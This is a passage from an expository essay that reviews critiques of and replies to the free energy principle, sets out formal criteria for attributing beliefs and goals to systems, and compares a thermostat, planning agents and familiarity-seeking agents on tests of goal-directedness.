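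Friston and colleagues replied that some of these observations were correct but that none confounded the principle. They explained that it applies only to systems that satisfy both definitions of a blanket, which the early papers had not made explicit. This answers the first counterexample by narrowing the claim, so that persisting or having a physical surface is no longer enough for the principle to apply.

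Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined how many systems qualify. They studied a very simple class of systems, in which each part influences the others weakly and in proportion to its own value, with some random noise. Most of these systems had no exact blanket. The derivation also restricts circulating motion, the part of a system's movement that leaves surprise unchanged. The systems they studied met this restriction only when the different kinds of states influenced each other equally in both directions, a symmetry that living things usually lack.

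Their other objection applies even to systems that qualify. The principle describes the average motion of a system for a given state of its blanket, and this average can differ greatly from what the system does. Someone who crosses a bridge to work every morning and returns every evening has an average velocity of zero on the bridge, but they never stand still there. To predict which way they will walk, an observer has to know where they have come from. Aguilera and colleagues give an example of a system that spirals towards a resting point while the average motion points away from it.

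In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, Heins and Da Costa (2022) reply by deriving the conditions under which a lack of direct influence does produce a blanket. They suggest that large systems whose parts interact only with their neighbours may often meet these conditions, but leave checking realistic models to future work. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) accepts that the critics' derivations are largely correct and that the usual version of the principle is unsuitable for certain simple systems. He conjectures that a version based on whole paths through time, instead of states, would restore the principle's explanatory power.

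Biehl and colleagues point out that their criticisms do not affect agents that researchers assume from the start to minimise expected free energy. The criticisms therefore do not apply to the agents in the mazes and at the two doors, but they do weaken the argument that a system has beliefs because it persists. Even a flawless derivation would not settle the question of goals, because if it covered the stone, it would give the stone a "goal" of 12 °C in the garden and 25 °C in the greenhouse.

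### Does the principle predict any goal?

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), Steven Byrnes accepts that the cortex learns to predict its input, but objects to the principle as a theory of the whole brain. He calls it an unfalsifiable tautology and notes that its supporters agree. He grants that some tautologies are useful, as theorems are, but argues that whatever follows from the principle also follows directly from its premises, which he takes to be roughly that a thing regulates itself and holds together.

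Byrnes draws a practical test from this. If someone says that the principle implies that organisms behave in a certain way, one can look for a very simple self-regulating system that does not. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm without exploring anything, so the principle alone cannot imply curiosity, or a liking for food, company or light.

Byrnes also doubts that the language of prediction helps us understand simple systems. In one version of the theory, a thermostat "predicts" that the room will stay at a constant temperature, and the heater makes this come true. Byrnes asks what happens if two thermostats control the same heater. If one is set to 18 °C and the other to 21 °C, the room stays near 18 °C when both have to call for heat, and near 21 °C when either is enough. This is much easier to see by thinking about switches than by thinking about what the system predicts.

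In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023), Roman Leventov defends active inference as a general way of thinking about agents, in which goals are "just beliefs about the future". But Leventov concedes that the free energy principle concerns beliefs about the present, and does not have to explain where an agent's preferences come from or why the agent acts on them. On this view, active inference assumes that agents have preferences and act on them, and is inspired by the principle rather than derived from it.

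The two therefore largely agree that the principle predicts no particular goal, but they disagree about how useful it is. Byrnes describes a lizard that moves to warm places when cold and cool places when hot, and finds it simpler to say that the lizard learns from reward. Leventov answers that neither description is the natural one, and that scientists should find out which algorithm better predicts the lizard's behaviour. This is a fair standard, but it applies to models with specific preferences, like those in the snack experiment, and not to the principle itself.

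### Can desires and predictions share one mechanism?

Byrnes argues that changing predictions to match the world and changing the world to match predictions need at least partly different algorithms. The outcome shows what a failed prediction should have been, but a failed action doesn't show which other action would have worked. Many of the simulated bacteria that acted on preference alone got stuck this way.

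Leventov replies that the two algorithms work together in one brain, so both the combination and the parts are worth studying. He compares them to a pair of neural networks trained against each other, which researchers study both separately and as a system. Both points can be right. In the elbow example, one formula for free energy covers both belief and movement, but the agent lowers it by different operations, so a shared formula is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

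In December 2024, after Leventov's reply, Byrnes added that people can want something without expecting it and expect something without wanting it, which he regards as incompatible with the foundations of active inference. The objection is strong against the 2009 mountain car agent, whose learned expectations served as both forecast and goal. It is weaker against an agent with a separate preference distribution, which can prefer food while predicting that it will find none. However, this answer separates wanting from expecting, as Byrnes says a theory should. The self-prior partly recombines them, because the agent comes to prefer what it is used to.

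### Where to draw the line

In the 1970s, the biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished processes that reach an end through physical laws alone, such as a stone falling to the ground, from processes that a program guides, such as the growth of an embryo. His idea of a program was broad enough that a machine such as a thermostat could have one. Under a stricter criterion, only systems that compare the future consequences of their actions have purposes. Friston and colleagues rely on this criterion to distinguish reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour, and Leventov relies on it when he counts active inference, but not the free energy principle, as a theory of agency.

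If having a goal requires planning, then the goal is in the agent, because planning is a feature of the agent's mechanism. But it can be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent plans. The 2009 mountain car first backed away from its destination, as a planner would, although it did not compare possible futures.

Another approach is to check whether a description in terms of beliefs and goals is consistent with what happens inside the system. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) do this for beliefs in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*. An observer assigns a belief to each internal state. Whenever the system receives an input and changes state, the belief assigned to the new state must be the one that Bayes' rule gives.

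One example is a machine that stores only the number of heads it has seen minus the number of tails. An observer can interpret it as deciding whether a coin lands heads 80 or 20 per cent of the time. On this interpretation, if the machine began undecided and has seen two more heads than tails, it is now 94 per cent sure that the coin favours heads. The observer can also interpret it as deciding between 60 and 40 per cent, in which case the same count makes it only 69 per cent sure. Both interpretations stay consistent however the coin lands.

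The test excludes some readings. For example, if a machine has finitely many states and noise can move it from any state to any other, whatever its input, only trivial beliefs fit it. But when several readings fit, Virgo and colleagues say that we cannot choose between them from the machine's own workings alone. They leave open whether we could choose using wider facts, such as what a designer intended or what evolution selected for.

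*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extends the test to goals. A POMDP is a decision problem in which an agent cannot fully see the state of the world and tries to collect as much reward as possible. A system counts as solving one if its internal states change as correct Bayesian beliefs would and it always takes the best action given those beliefs. Neither the hidden states nor the reward has to exist physically. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as the system together with the interpretation, so on their account a goal belongs to the pair.

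The definition is also strict enough to exclude systems that only approximate Bayesian beliefs, as most active inference agents do. Even an agent with exact beliefs may not qualify if the observer takes the logarithm of its preference distribution as the reward, because the agent will sometimes give up reward to gain information.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) consider only behaviour in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible series of inputs and tries to describe it as maximising the chance that some event happens at least once. They prove that every system has such a description, though it may be trivial. For instance, if success is impossible whatever the system does, all behaviour is equally good. They also prove that a system has a description under which its behaviour is the only optimal one if and only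 if the system is deterministic. Even the stone has such a description, since lying still is the only optimal behaviour if the goal requires never moving.

The beliefs in such a description depend on the goal. Suppose a rescuer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a castaway is on island A and a 40 per cent chance that the castaway is on island B. The rescuer can signal only one island at a time and gets no reply. After signalling A, the rescuer should signal B, even without new evidence, because a second signal to A would add nothing. An observer can describe this choice as if the rescuer now believed that the first signal had failed. McGregor and colleagues show that this way of updating beliefs always gives a permissible description, and that the observer can also construct one that uses ordinary Bayesian updating.

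More behavioural data cannot single out one description, because the theorist in this argument already has all of it. An experimenter can still name a goal first, then change something in the system or its surroundings and see whether the description predicts the result.

### A thermostat, a planner and a seeker of familiar states

The four tests of goal-directedness are a simple way to do this. The table applies them to a thermostat, to agents that plan by expected free energy, and to two agents that seek familiar states, SMiRL and the simulated infant with a self-prior. "Inferred" means that the answer follows from how the system works, and "measured" means that researchers observed it in simulations.

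| Test | Thermostat | Planner | Seeker of familiar states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same end from different starts | Yes (inferred) | Yes (measured): it usually reached the goal from random places in a maze | Yes (measured): the infant reached for the sticker from different hand positions |
| Recovery from disturbance | Yes (inferred) | Yes, if it replans after each step (inferred) | Yes (measured): SMiRL stayed on its pedestal when pushed |
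| Another route when blocked | No (inferred) | Probably: it took a detour when a stronger preference ruled out a short cut (measured in single runs) | Sometimes (measured): SMiRL found the safe room when the doors moved, after training with a novelty bonus |
| Change when the outcome loses value | Unclear | Yes (inferred): the two-door calculation | Yes, but slowly (measured): the infant stopped reaching for a sticker it had got used to |

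The thermostat's last result is unclear because turning down the dial stops the heating at once but also changes the rule that controls the switch. A better test would replace the heater with a cooler. The thermostat would keep switching the cooler on and make the room colder, whereas a planner that had learned what the cooler did would leave it off.

The infant's last result is better evidence, because only its record of past sensations changed. The infant also plans, so an agent can both seek the familiar and plan. SMiRL, by contrast, follows a trained rule and does not compare futures when it acts. It passes several of the behavioural tests but would fail one that required planning.

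Someone watching SMiRL play Tetris might reasonably say that its goal is to clear rows, while someone who knew how it worked would say that it seeks familiar boards. Both descriptions predict the same moves in an ordinary game, but only the second predicts the checkerboard patterns that the agent built when researchers put such patterns in its record.
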